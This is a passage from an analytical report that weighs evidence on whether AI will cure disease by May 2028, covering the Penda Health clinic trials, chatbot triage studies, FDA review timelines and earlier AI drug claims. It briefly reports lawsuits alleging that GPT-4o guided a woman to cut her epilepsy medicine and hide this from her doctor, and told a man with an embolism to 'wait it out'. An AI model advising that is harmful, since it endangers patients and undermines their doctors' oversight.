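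The 300 million figure is up from about 230 million in January, a number Fortune (2026) took from an OpenAI blog post. Most of the increase seems to come from ChatGPT's overall growth. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in January, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and well over a billion by September. In both months, at most about three in ten users asked about health. The January count also included questions about wellness, so it would cover someone planning a running routine.

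Some of these questions affect medical care. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional.

### The clinics in Nairobi

The best evidence on OpenAI's models in real care comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and an internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal but has to open a red one before continuing.

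Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. The officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow signal prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

The first study covered 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians, and independent doctors read the notes without knowing who the patients were. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the group with AI made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Many of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

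The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the doctors found such an error in roughly a third of visits without it. Yet when Penda's staff phoned patients afterwards, only about one in 25 said they were not feeling better. People who visit a clinic with a cold or an upset stomach usually recover even if the notes contain a mistake, so it is hard for any tool to improve their health much.

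*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Its primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and unresolved symptoms.

| What happened to patients | With AI | Without AI |
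|---|---|---|
| First study: not feeling better when staff phoned | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Trial: treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Trial: death or admission to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Chance could explain all three differences. In the trial, slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure, but after the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI. The confidence interval for the adjusted result ran from 45 per cent lower odds to 8 per cent higher. Adjustment can reverse the result because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At Kawangware, for example, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Kawangware, the unadjusted figures make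 the tool look worse than it is. Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" and noted that it was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the unadjusted rate was higher with AI.

The tool did improve the notes. A panel of Kenyan family doctors rated 2,000 visits and more often found the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. Some of this improvement may be in the notes rather than the care, because the tool also prompts officers to write fuller notes. The panel considered about 92 per cent of the red alerts it reviewed safe and appropriate, and about 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of these cases, so the tool might do more good if they trusted it more. The model cost 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

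Treatment failures were so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Bilal Mateen, a co-author who works for the health charity PATH. At this trial's pace, enrolling that many would take more than three years. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so it would need about five months if it could enrol nearly all of them and follow them up as part of ordinary care.

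A larger trial might well find a benefit, especially since the models of late 2026 are much better than GPT-4o. The benefit would probably be small, since Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes that the effect may also differ in richer countries, where the standard of care is already high.

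OpenAI's supporters have sometimes exaggerated these results. The notes for *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, describe a randomised trial with Penda that showed "a statistically significant improvement in outcomes" for patients, but neither study found such an improvement. Anyone judging Brockman's forecast in 2028 should check the original papers, because similar mistakes are likely.

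### When patients ask for themselves

In Kenya a trained person read the AI's advice before acting on it, but most of ChatGPT's 300 million health users have no such help. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people manage by themselves in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of imaginary patients, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

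When the researchers gave the chatbots the full descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, worse than the group without chatbots. The chatbot users were about as good as that group at choosing what to do, but most people in every group chose wrongly.

Many users left out important symptoms, so the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of conversations. Even when they did, users often failed to pick it out from the wrong suggestions. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

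Linking a person's medical records to ChatGPT might help with the first problem, since the model would no longer depend on the user to remember everything. It would not help someone choose between three plausible diagnoses. The study is limited because its participants were not ill, and people may describe their own pain more carefully than a stranger's. Newer models are also better at asking questions. Still, the researchers found that neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do, so better test scores alone cannot show that the problem is gone.

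Doctors can also have trouble using AI to improve their diagnoses. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored only slightly better than those who could not, and GPT-4 alone scored higher than both groups.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of emergencies. This result is weaker than it looks because, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) points out, it rests on 64 answers to variations of four case descriptions, covering two illnesses. The test also made the chatbot answer with a single letter and did not let it ask questions.

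Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, but gave the same four cases to six other models. With the original wording, the models underestimated the urgency 17 per cent of the time. When they could answer freely, the figure rose to 50 per cent, although all of those answers told the patient to see a doctor the same day. Whether that is a dangerous mistake depends on how quickly the patient gets worse and whether a doctor is available, so a better test would follow real patients.

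### Rescues, harms and missed diagnoses

Some individual cases are impressive. In 2023 the American programme Today reported on a boy called Alex, who had seen 17 doctors in three years about his pain. His mother typed his MRI notes into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue attaches to the spinal cord and stretches it. A neurosurgeon agreed and operated. OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT* (2026) describes how ChatGPT prompted Lauren Bannon to ask for a thyroid test. The result led to scans that revealed cancer. ChatGPT had suggested a different thyroid disease, so the discovery was partly luck, but she might not have had the scans without that suggestion.

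Individual stories can settle little about medical chatbots, and two cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, suggest opposite conclusions. According to a Chinese article from October, a man in Guizhou province was in hospital with unexplained stomach pain when his former wife consulted a chatbot from the company Ant. The chatbot suggested an embolism, and doctors operated in time. Rock Health (2026) reports that a man in Florida, whose symptoms turned out to be caused by an embolism, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT told him to "wait it out".

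With so many users, stories of both rescues and harms are inevitable. If ChatGPT saved one in every million people who ask it about their health each week, it would save 300 people a week, and if it harmed people at the same rate, it would harm 300. People are also more likely to tell a journalist about a correct diagnosis than about a wrong one that led to a wasted afternoon and an unnecessary blood test. Even in Alex's case, nobody can know whether an eighteenth doctor would have found the answer without ChatGPT.

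Some of the harms are serious. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a man who had consulted ChatGPT about cutting salt from his diet. He replaced it with sodium bromide for three months and arrived at hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not check what the chatbot had told him. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Dupré, 2026) reports that a family is suing OpenAI over the death of a woman with epilepsy. According to the lawsuit, GPT-4o guided her through reducing her medicine and suggested that she hide this from her doctor. No court has tested the claim yet. Penda also used GPT-4o, but there a clinical officer could reject bad advice before it reached the patient.

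To find out whether AI helps people with unexplained illnesses, researchers would need to recruit patients before anyone knew how their cases would end, and randomly choose whose doctors used AI. A year later, an independent panel would check which diagnoses were right and how the patients were doing. If ordinary care found a helpful treatment for five patients in 100, and care with AI for ten, the trial would need about 430 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That is far fewer than the 139,000 for Penda's tool, because doctors so often fail to find a treatment that helps these patients.

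Tests on past cases suggest that such a trial would be worthwhile. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its diagnostic system solved up to 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while a group of 21 doctors averaged 20 per cent. The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage, because they could not look anything up or consult a colleague. Specialised biology models can also help. popEVE, a model from Harvard Medical School and a research centre in Barcelona, ranks a patient's genetic mutations by how likely they are to cause severe disease, so a geneticist knows which to examine first.

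But a correct diagnosis often doesn't lead to a treatment, because only about one in 20 rare diseases has an approved medicine. A diagnosis can still spare a family years of tests and guide decisions about having children, though under the middle reading of the forecast it would count only if patients were measurably better off.

### Old medicines for rare diseases

Repurposing existing drugs may offer a treatment to patients who have no approved one. The best-known programme belongs to Every Cure, an American charity that David Fajgenbaum co-founded in 2022. Fajgenbaum is a doctor with Castleman disease, in which the immune system attacks the body's own organs. He nearly died of it several times before he worked out that sirolimus, a drug for transplant patients, might help him. He has been in remission since 2014.

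Every Cure wants to make such discoveries less dependent on a patient who happens to be a medical researcher. Its software scores thousands of approved medicines against about 18,000 diseases using a knowledge graph, the kind of tool BenevolentAI used to propose baricitinib for Covid-19. Scientists then review the highest-scoring pairs to find ones that deserve a trial. In 2024 a US government agency, ARPA-H, committed more than $48 million to the project.

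In an early result from 2025, Fajgenbaum and colleagues described a man with Castleman disease who had run out of treatments and was about to enter hospice care. Their model ranked adalimumab, a common arthritis medicine, as the most promising treatment. He took it and was still in remission nearly two years later. The judges would give AI a B for that idea, but the evidence is a single patient, so it could not satisfy the middle reading even if it were new.

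One treatment that Every Cure promotes did not begin with AI. It uses lidocaine, a cheap local anaesthetic, around breast tumours just before surgery. Indian surgeons had already tested this in a trial of 1,600 women and reported better survival in 2023. If other countries adopted it in 2027, patients might benefit a great deal, but the surgeons would deserve the credit.

OpenAI's head of health, Nate Gross, is optimistic about repurposing existing drugs. In StationLM's *OpenAI Podcast*, he describes "medications that have been sitting on a shelf" for which AI has found uses that help patients. Each new use would still need a trial, and for a rare disease, finding enough patients is usually the slowest part. Such a trial might recruit only a few patients a month, even with dozens of hospitals taking part.

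### Would this count as curing disease?

OpenAI's health tools could satisfy the middle reading sooner than any medicine its models have yet to design. The software and the treatments already exist, so researchers could start a trial in early 2027 and publish before May 2028. The difficulty is choosing a condition in which AI can make a large enough difference in that time. The Kenyan trial was meant to cover almost every reason people visit a clinic, and most of those patients recovered anyway.

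High blood pressure would be a better choice. Good medicines are cheap, many people who need them take none or too little, and the FDA already accepts blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint. Researchers could detect an average difference of five points in about 300 people over perhaps six months. A fall of that size would prevent roughly one in ten heart attacks and strokes. The AI would have to recommend a medicine or a change of dose, because software that only reminded patients to take their pills would not meet the rule on AI's share. The attempt could still fail. In Kenya, officers with AI Consult diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure no more often than officers without it.

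If such a trial succeeded with one of OpenAI's models, the answer to the middle question would be yes for OpenAI alone and for AI in general. Few people would call the result a cure, since patients have to keep taking blood-pressure pills, so it would fit better under "health", the second of Brockman's three areas.

Getting an existing treatment to more people could count as curing disease in the ordinary sense. Hepatitis C pills, for example, clear the virus in more than 95 per cent of patients, usually within 12 weeks, but most infected people in the world don't know they have it. An AI system could search medical records for people at risk, and their doctors could then test and treat them. If more people were cured than in clinics without the system, AI would have contributed to the "curing of diseases". This still wouldn't satisfy the strong reading of Brockman's forecast, because hepatitis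 C already had a cure when he spoke.

His wife's illness is a harder case, because doctors can only manage POTS, not reliably cure it. In an interview a few days before the Napa session, Singhal made more modest claims than Brockman. He hoped models would one day use ten years of a person's records to predict illnesses that doctors cannot foresee, but said this work was still at a very early stage.

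## Medicines that could reach a decision by May 2028

A new medicine can win FDA approval by May 2028 only if it was already close to the end of testing when Brockman spoke. The FDA takes most of a year to review an application, and a company normally needs finished Phase 3 results before it can apply. Several medicines that can credibly be called AI-discovered are in late trials. Only zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, has an FDA decision due in the forecast window, and its trial results came out too early to count toward Brockman's forecast.

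None of the three readings requires approval. The middle reading requires a public trial result by 4 May 2028, so a medicine could satisfy it while the FDA was still reviewing the application, or before the company had applied.

### Counting back from the deadline

When a company applies to sell a new molecule, the FDA first spends 60 days checking whether the application is complete enough to review. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, a set of commitments the agency negotiated with the drug industry, then allows ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review. Priority usually goes to medicines that would be a significant improvement for people with a serious disease. A company that wants an answer by 4 May 2028 therefore has to apply about 12 months ahead, by early May 2027, for a standard review, or about eight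 months ahead, by early September 2027, for a priority review.

The FDA promises to meet these targets for 90 per cent of applications, but it usually does better. When it reported on the 2025 fiscal year, it had so far met them for every new molecule, although it was still reviewing some of that year's applications.

The FDA may also refuse to approve a medicine. A company that fixes the problems and reapplies waits another two to six months. The FDA can extend a review by three months if the company submits a major new study or analysis during it. To leave time for one extension, a company would have to apply by early February 2027 for a standard review or early June 2027 for a priority review.

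The review period is a little shorter for a new use of an approved medicine, because it starts on the day the application arrives. The FDA aims to decide within ten months, or six with priority review, so a company with priority review could apply as late as November 2027 and get a decision by May 2028. The FDA's current commitments to these targets will have expired by that November, but the targets have changed little in past renewals.

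Before applying, the company must gather the last patients' data, analyse them and write a very long application. Takeda announced its first Phase 3 results for zasocitinib in December 2025. The FDA's target of mid-March 2027 for a decision under priority review implies that Takeda applied around July 2026, about seven months after announcing those results. The table allows six months for this work.

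| Route | Time from application to decision | Latest application | Latest final visit in Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New molecule, standard review | 12 months | Early May 2027 | Early November 2026 |
| New molecule, priority review | 8 months | Early September 2027 | Early March 2027 |
| New use, standard review | 10 months | Early July 2027 | Early January 2027 |
| New use, priority review | 6 months | Early November 2027 | Early May 2027 |
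| New molecule with a national priority voucher | About 2 months | Early March 2028 | Early September 2027 |

For a decision by May 2028 under standard review, the last patient would have to finish Phase 3 by about the time Brockman spoke in Napa. Priority review allows four more months to finish the trial. Even then, if the trial follows each patient for a year, the last one would have to join by March 2026.

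The middle reading leaves more time. Companies often announce their main result one to three months after the last patient visit, so a trial that ended in February 2028 could still count if the company announced its result promptly. In a trial that follows each patient for a year, the last patient would have to join by February 2027.

A company can sometimes apply for approval sooner by using Phase 2 results and a surrogate endpoint, as imatinib's developer did. The FDA calls this accelerated approval and uses it mainly for cancer and other serious diseases with few good treatments. A medicine now in Phase 2 could meet the September 2027 date this way.

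### Faster reviews in 2026

In June 2025 the FDA announced a program to speed up its review of medicines that serve a national priority. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page gives a target of one to two months and lists five ways to qualify: responding to a public health crisis, offering a breakthrough treatment, meeting a large unmet need, moving production to the United States, or making medicines more affordable. Each voucher covers one product, and a company can't sell its voucher to another company. To save time, the FDA reads parts of the application as they arrive and brings its reviewers and senior officials together to discuss it. The medicine still has to meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness.

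The programme has produced some very quick decisions. In April 2026 the agency approved Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill orforglipron 50 days after filing, according to the FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026). That was 294 days before the ordinary target of 20 January 2027. Counting back from that target under the standard clock suggests that Lilly applied around 20 January 2026, so the whole wait was probably closer to ten weeks.

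It is unclear whether other companies can still use this route. McGovern (2026) writes in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that 22 medicines had received vouchers and 12 of them had won approval. The FDA had awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. On 12 November, eight days after Brockman's forecast, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department, which oversees the FDA, disputes this and says the agency is refining the programme after a public hearing. One of Reuters' sources said companies can still apply but their applications do not advance.

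A voucher would have limited value for most of the AI-derived medicines, because it shortens only the review. A medicine whose trial ends in December 2028 can't be approved by May 2028, even with a two-month review.

A strong cancer medicine may not need a voucher. Daraxonrasib, a new medicine for pancreatic cancer, had one, but McGovern notes that the FDA approved it on a schedule typical for a breakthrough cancer therapy. The agency gives a medicine "breakthrough" status when early results suggest a substantial improvement over existing treatments. The company then gets more FDA advice during development and often a priority review.

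### Treatments made for a single mutation

Some genetic treatments can reach a patient much faster than an ordinary medicine. In early 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby called KJ Muldoon, whose liver couldn't clear ammonia from his blood because of a rare mutation. Scientists had designed, made and tested a gene editor for his mutation in about six months, and the FDA took a week to allow the treatment. KJ could then eat more protein and take less medicine, although his doctors did not claim to have cured him. A headline in BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* collection calls the treatment a possible blueprint for diseases that have only one known patient.

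Allowing doctors to treat one child is different from approving a product for sale. In February 2026 the FDA proposed a way for companies to win approval for such treatments when there are too few patients for a randomised trial. A company would have to identify a specific abnormality clearly linked to the disease and show that the treatment acts directly on that abnormality or biology close to it, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026).

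The agency calls this the "plausible mechanism" framework, but it's not a separate route with its own deadline. Law firm McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* explains that companies must still meet the existing legal standards. The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) is a draft, and its recommendations are not binding.

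A second draft followed in October. Under the FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), one application could cover several versions of a gene-editing treatment if they all produced the same kind of correction in a disease caused by a single gene. For example, a company might keep the editing protein the same and change only the guide RNA, the short strand that leads the protein to a patient's mutation. The company would define in advance which parts could vary. According to MichBio's *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, a trade association's summary, new versions within those limits might not need a new clinical trial, but the company would still have to check each one for unintended edits.

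This could eventually save years for families with very rare mutations. However, the first version would still need the ordinary review of eight or 12 months. A company would gain much time only later, if it wanted to widen the permitted limits. It would then need the FDA to approve a manufacturing change, which the agency aims to decide on within four months.

### Which AI-derived medicines are closest?

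The table lists six programmes that have gone beyond Phase 1 and whose developers used AI or related computer methods. Dozens of other AI-derived candidates are at earlier stages. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, has no drug far enough along to include.

| Medicine and disease | Stage and size | Main measure | Expected result | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, plaque psoriasis | Under FDA review after three Phase 3 trials in 2,407 people | Skin clearance after 16 weeks | FDA decision by mid-March 2027 | C |
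| Zovegalisib, advanced breast cancer | Phase 3, several hundred people | Time until the cancer grows or the patient dies | Perhaps the first half of 2028 | C |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials, about 1,600 people | Asthma attacks over 52 weeks | After final visits in December 2028 and January 2029 | C, possibly B |
| Rentosertib, lung fibrosis | Phase 3, 320 people | Loss of lung capacity over 52 weeks | December 2029 | A |
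| REC-4881, inherited bowel polyps | Phase 1b/2, small | Safety and the amount of polyp tissue | Early results in 2025; date of a larger trial uncertain | B |
| Zovegalisib, abnormal blood vessels | Phase 1/2, small | Safety and early signs of benefit | First results in 2026; later dates uncertain | C |

All six would be better treatments rather than cures, so even perfect trial results would not satisfy the strong reading. The psoriasis, asthma and lung medicines control or slow a disease for as long as patients take them. Zovegalisib delays the growth of a breast cancer that has already spread. REC-4881 shrinks polyps but does not correct the inherited fault that causes them.

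### Zovegalisib and the breast cancer trial

Zovegalisib is the only one of these medicines that might produce a new Phase 3 result by the deadline. It blocks the enzyme PI3Kα, which promotes cell growth. A mutation makes this enzyme too active in about four in ten cases of the most common type of breast cancer. Older PI3Kα medicines also block the normal enzyme, which helps control blood sugar, so they can cause dangerous side effects. Relay Therapeutics designed zovegalisib to act mainly on the mutated form.

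In an earlier trial, half of the patients who took zovegalisib with a hormone treatment, all of whom had already had several treatments, went at least 11.1 months before their cancer grew or they died, according to Relay Therapeutics (2026). The equivalent figure for capivasertib, the rival medicine in the Phase 3 trial, was 7.3 months in a separate trial. Patients in separate trials can differ in ways that affect the results, so only a direct comparison can show which medicine is better.

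Relay began that comparison in mid-2025, and the medicine has breakthrough status for the patients in the trial. Researchers have to wait for the result until enough cancers have grown. If recruitment takes about two years, the last patient will join in mid-2027. Half of the comparison group's cancers are likely to grow within about seven months, so the result could arrive in the first half of 2028, before or after the May deadline. An FDA decision by the deadline is much less likely, because Relay would have to apply by September 2027. That would probably require an early look at the data to show an unusually large benefit.

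Whether a success would count depends on how much AI contributed to the drug's discovery. Relay's scientists used detailed images of the whole enzyme and long computer simulations of its movements to learn how the mutated form differs from the normal one. They then searched a large chemical library for molecules that could exploit the difference. This resembles the physics-based work behind zasocitinib, so it gets the same grade, C, which normally isn't enough to count. A good result in spring 2028 would probably still bring headlines about an AI breast cancer drug, so the judges should ask Relay before then whether a trained model proposed any essential part of the molecule.

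Zovegalisib could also reach the FDA sooner as a treatment for abnormal growth of blood vessels and other tissues, which the same mutations can cause, often from birth. Relay Therapeutics (2026) reported positive first results in patients with these conditions and is enrolling more. In 2022 the FDA granted accelerated approval to an older PI3Kα medicine, alpelisib, for a related group of overgrowth disorders after reviewing the records of 37 patients. With similarly limited evidence, Relay might be able to apply before September 2027. That would be quick for a medicine still in Phase 1/2, and it would still be unclear how much AI had contributed.

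### The asthma antibody and Recursion's polyp medicine

GB-0895 is an antibody from the American company Generate:Biomedicines. It blocks TSLP, a protein that irritated airways release, triggering inflammation. Its main attraction is that patients would need only two injections a year. The antibody has a half-life of about 89 days, according to a company announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, so roughly a quarter of a dose remains in the body after six months. Patients usually inject tezepelumab, a TSLP antibody that is already available, every four weeks.

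The larger programme consists of two nearly identical trials. CenterWatch's *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 Adjunctive Therapy in Adults and Adolescents* lists 786 participants for one of them, SOLAIRIA-1. All patients keep taking their usual asthma medicines and are randomly assigned to add either GB-0895 or a placebo. The researchers count serious attacks over 52 weeks. A good result would show that the antibody helps, but not that it works better than tezepelumab.

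SOLAIRIA-1 began on 3 December 2025 and is due to end on 1 December 2028, according to the American Lung Association's *A Study to Investigate GB-0895 Adjunctive Therapy in Adults and Adolescents*. The other trial's last measurements are due a month later, according to Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations. To publish by May 2028, Generate would have to finish SOLAIRIA-1 about ten months early. Trials sometimes recruit faster than planned, but more often they run late.

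Generate describes GB-0895 as "engineered with AI" in an announcement reproduced in the University of Liverpool's *Generate:Biomedicines to initiate global phase 3 studies of GB-0895*. AI did not supply the target, because tezepelumab had already shown that blocking TSLP helps people with asthma. AI's contribution rates a C if Generate's software improved an existing antibody, but would rate a B if the company could show that the software designed the part that binds TSLP.

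AI played a clearer role in finding REC-4881, but there is much less evidence for this drug. Recursion, an American company, photographs cells in which a disease gene is switched off and uses machine learning to find compounds that make the cells look healthy again. It used this method to identify REC-4881, which Takeda had originally developed for cancer, as a possible treatment for familial adenomatous polyposis. People with this inherited disease grow hundreds of polyps in the bowel and almost always get cancer unless surgeons remove the colon. In 2025 Recursion reported that 12 weeks of treatment had reduced the amount of polyp tissue by a median of 43 per cent in 12 patients.

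That is encouraging for a disease with no approved medicine. But the trial had no comparison group, so it could not satisfy the middle reading. Recursion would need to start a randomised trial almost immediately and finish it in little more than a year. In 2025 the company dropped another medicine, REC-994, for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after early signs of benefit faded in longer follow-up.

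### Starting from nothing in November 2026

If GPT-6.2 had proposed a promising new molecule on the day Brockman spoke, chemists would first have to turn it into a drug candidate. Insilico has said that this stage took it 13 months on average between 2021 and 2024, and nine months at the fastest. At the fastest pace, the candidate would be ready in August 2027.

It would then have to manufacture a pure supply and test it in animals for harm, which often takes nine to 12 months. The FDA then has 30 days to review the plans before a trial can begin. Even with the shortest of these times, the first volunteer would take the medicine in June 2028, a month after the deadline. A company willing to risk wasting money could do some of this work in parallel and might start Phase 1 in early 2028.

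Better AI could shorten the search for a candidate further. If a model produced a perfect candidate in a single day, Phase 1 could start around September 2027. For a cancer medicine, the volunteers would be patients, so doctors might see tumours shrink by May 2028. That could well satisfy the weak reading, but the middle reading needs a fair comparison, which a Phase 1 trial normally doesn't have.

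Gene editing is an exception to this timetable, as KJ's treatment showed. A scientist could use AI to design an editor for a child's mutation in early 2027 and treat the child that summer. AI can already contribute an essential part. In 2024, the company Profluent used a language model to design a gene-editing protein that works in human cells. But treating one child wouldn't be enough for the strong reading, because the study would need at least ten patients. They would normally have to finish treatment by 4 May 2027, a year before the deadline. That is six months after Brockman spoke, about as long as KJ's doctors needed to prepare treatment for one child.

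An outbreak of a deadly infection could also speed up a medicine's development. In February 2020 the Canadian company AbCellera began searching the blood of a recovered Covid patient for useful antibodies. Eli Lilly gave one of them to the first patient in June, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use that November. Trials can be quick when an infection kills within weeks. During the Ebola outbreak in Congo, researchers began comparing four treatments in November 2018. By the following August they had a clear answer, as about 35 per cent of patients on the two best antibodies had died, compared with 50 per cent on an older one.

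An antibody that AI designed against a similar virus in early 2027 might reach patients that summer and have a trial result by spring 2028, which would satisfy the middle reading. That schedule would require an outbreak large enough to test the antibody and a company ready to manufacture it immediately.

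## Earlier promises of AI cures and what became of them

Earlier promises of medical advances from AI have a mixed record. IBM's cancer software was never proven to help patients, and the first drugs that companies advertised as AI-designed failed. But DeepMind delivered the protein structures it had promised. Some of the boldest forecasts, such as an end to disease, can't be judged until the 2030s.

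The table lists exactly what each speaker claimed and by when, which we also need to know to judge Brockman's forecast. A promise counts as slipped if the speaker has moved the date, and as untestable if no event could prove it wrong.

| Promise | Made | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Watson will help to end cancer | October 2013 | None | IBM has sold the business | Failed |
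| Watson will cover 12 types of cancer | 2017 | End of 2017 | IBM reported 13 in 2018 | Kept, perhaps late |
| Recursion will find 100 drugs good enough for human trials | In its early years | Ten years | It had four after about ten years | Failed |
| Exscientia's DSP-1181 will become a treatment | January 2020 | None | Its developer abandoned it | Failed |
| Exscientia will have a second molecule ready for trials | January 2020 | End of 2020 | A trial began that December | Kept |
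| DeepMind will publish over 100 million protein structures | July 2021 | "The coming months" | It had published 200 million by July 2022 | Kept |
| BenevolentAI's drugs will succeed more often | December 2021 | None | Its lead drug failed | Untestable so far |
| AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10 (Amodei) | October 2024 | 2031 at the earliest | The period may have only just begun | Not yet due |
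| Isomorphic Labs will start its first human trial | January 2025 | End of 2025, then end of 2026 | No trial announced | Slipped |
| AI will make personal cancer vaccines in 48 hours (Ellison) | January 2025 | None | The nearest products take weeks | Untestable |
| The end of disease is within reach (Hassabis) | April 2025 | About 2035 | Most diseases remain | Not yet due |

### Watson for Oncology

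In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM soon began to apply the technology to cancer. In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it would use Watson in a mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia, but gave no date.

IBM built a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered a patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into those it recommended, those worth considering and those to avoid. According to internal documents that the medical news site STAT reported on in 2018, specialists had trained it largely on invented patients. The number of these ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Its advice therefore reflected the preferences of a few doctors at one wealthy hospital. For one invented patient, who was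 bleeding badly, it recommended a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

Most studies of Watson measured how often it agreed with doctors. In Bangalore it agreed with specialists in 93 per cent of breast cancer cases, but at a Danish hospital it agreed in only about a third of cases. We can't learn much from either figure about whether Watson helped patients, because agreement leaves the treatment unchanged and disagreement doesn't show who was right. IBM never published a fair comparison in which Watson's patients did better, so Watson would not have satisfied the middle reading.

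MD Anderson stopped its project in 2016, after spending about $62 million without using the software to treat patients. In 2022 IBM sold most of its health data business, reportedly for a little over $1 billion, after spending about $4 billion to buy health companies.

IBM did keep a narrower promise. In 2017 it said Watson would cover at least 12 types of cancer by the end of the year, and in 2018 it reported that Watson covered 13. But IBM could meet that target just by extending its own software.

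### The first AI-designed drugs

On 30 January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner, now called Sumitomo Pharma, announced that DSP-1181, which they said they had created with AI, had entered a Phase 1 trial in Japan as a possible treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Andrew Hopkins, Exscientia's chief executive, called this "a key milestone in drug discovery". According to the University of Dundee's *Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma and Exscientia Joint Development New Drug Candidate* (2020), the exploratory research took less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years.

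The press soon exaggerated the claim. Pharmafile's *Exscientia creates first drug using AI* (2020) reported that AI had cut "drug development time" from four and a half years to one, but the companies had claimed this only for the first part of the work, before any trials.

Sumitomo disclosed in January 2022 that it had abandoned DSP-1181 because the drug did not meet the trial's criteria, so its evidence grade never got beyond 4. The software may well have saved more than three years, even though no patient will use the drug. Its AI grade would be a B if the software proposed the molecule, but an analyst at CAS, which keeps a database of known chemicals, found that DSP-1181 has the same basic shape as haloperidol, an antipsychotic from the 1950s.

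In the same month as the DSP-1181 announcement, Exscientia said it hoped to have another molecule ready for trials by the end of 2020. It met that goal when EXS-21546, a cancer drug, entered a trial that December, but patients got no benefit from the drug. The company wound down the trial in October 2023 because its modelling suggested that an effective dose would be too close to a harmful one. Hopkins insisted that the drug had not failed and called the move "a strategic decision" to favour two others, according to Endpoints News' *After years of hype, the first AI-designed drugs fall short*.

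BenevolentAI, which had proposed baricitinib for Covid-19, made larger claims for its own drugs. Citeline's *BenevolentAI Scoops $115M For AI Drug Development* said the company's approach could take four years off early development. In December 2021 Odyssey, an investment company about to merge with BenevolentAI, told investors that BenevolentAI's drugs would have "a higher probability of clinical success" than those found by traditional methods.

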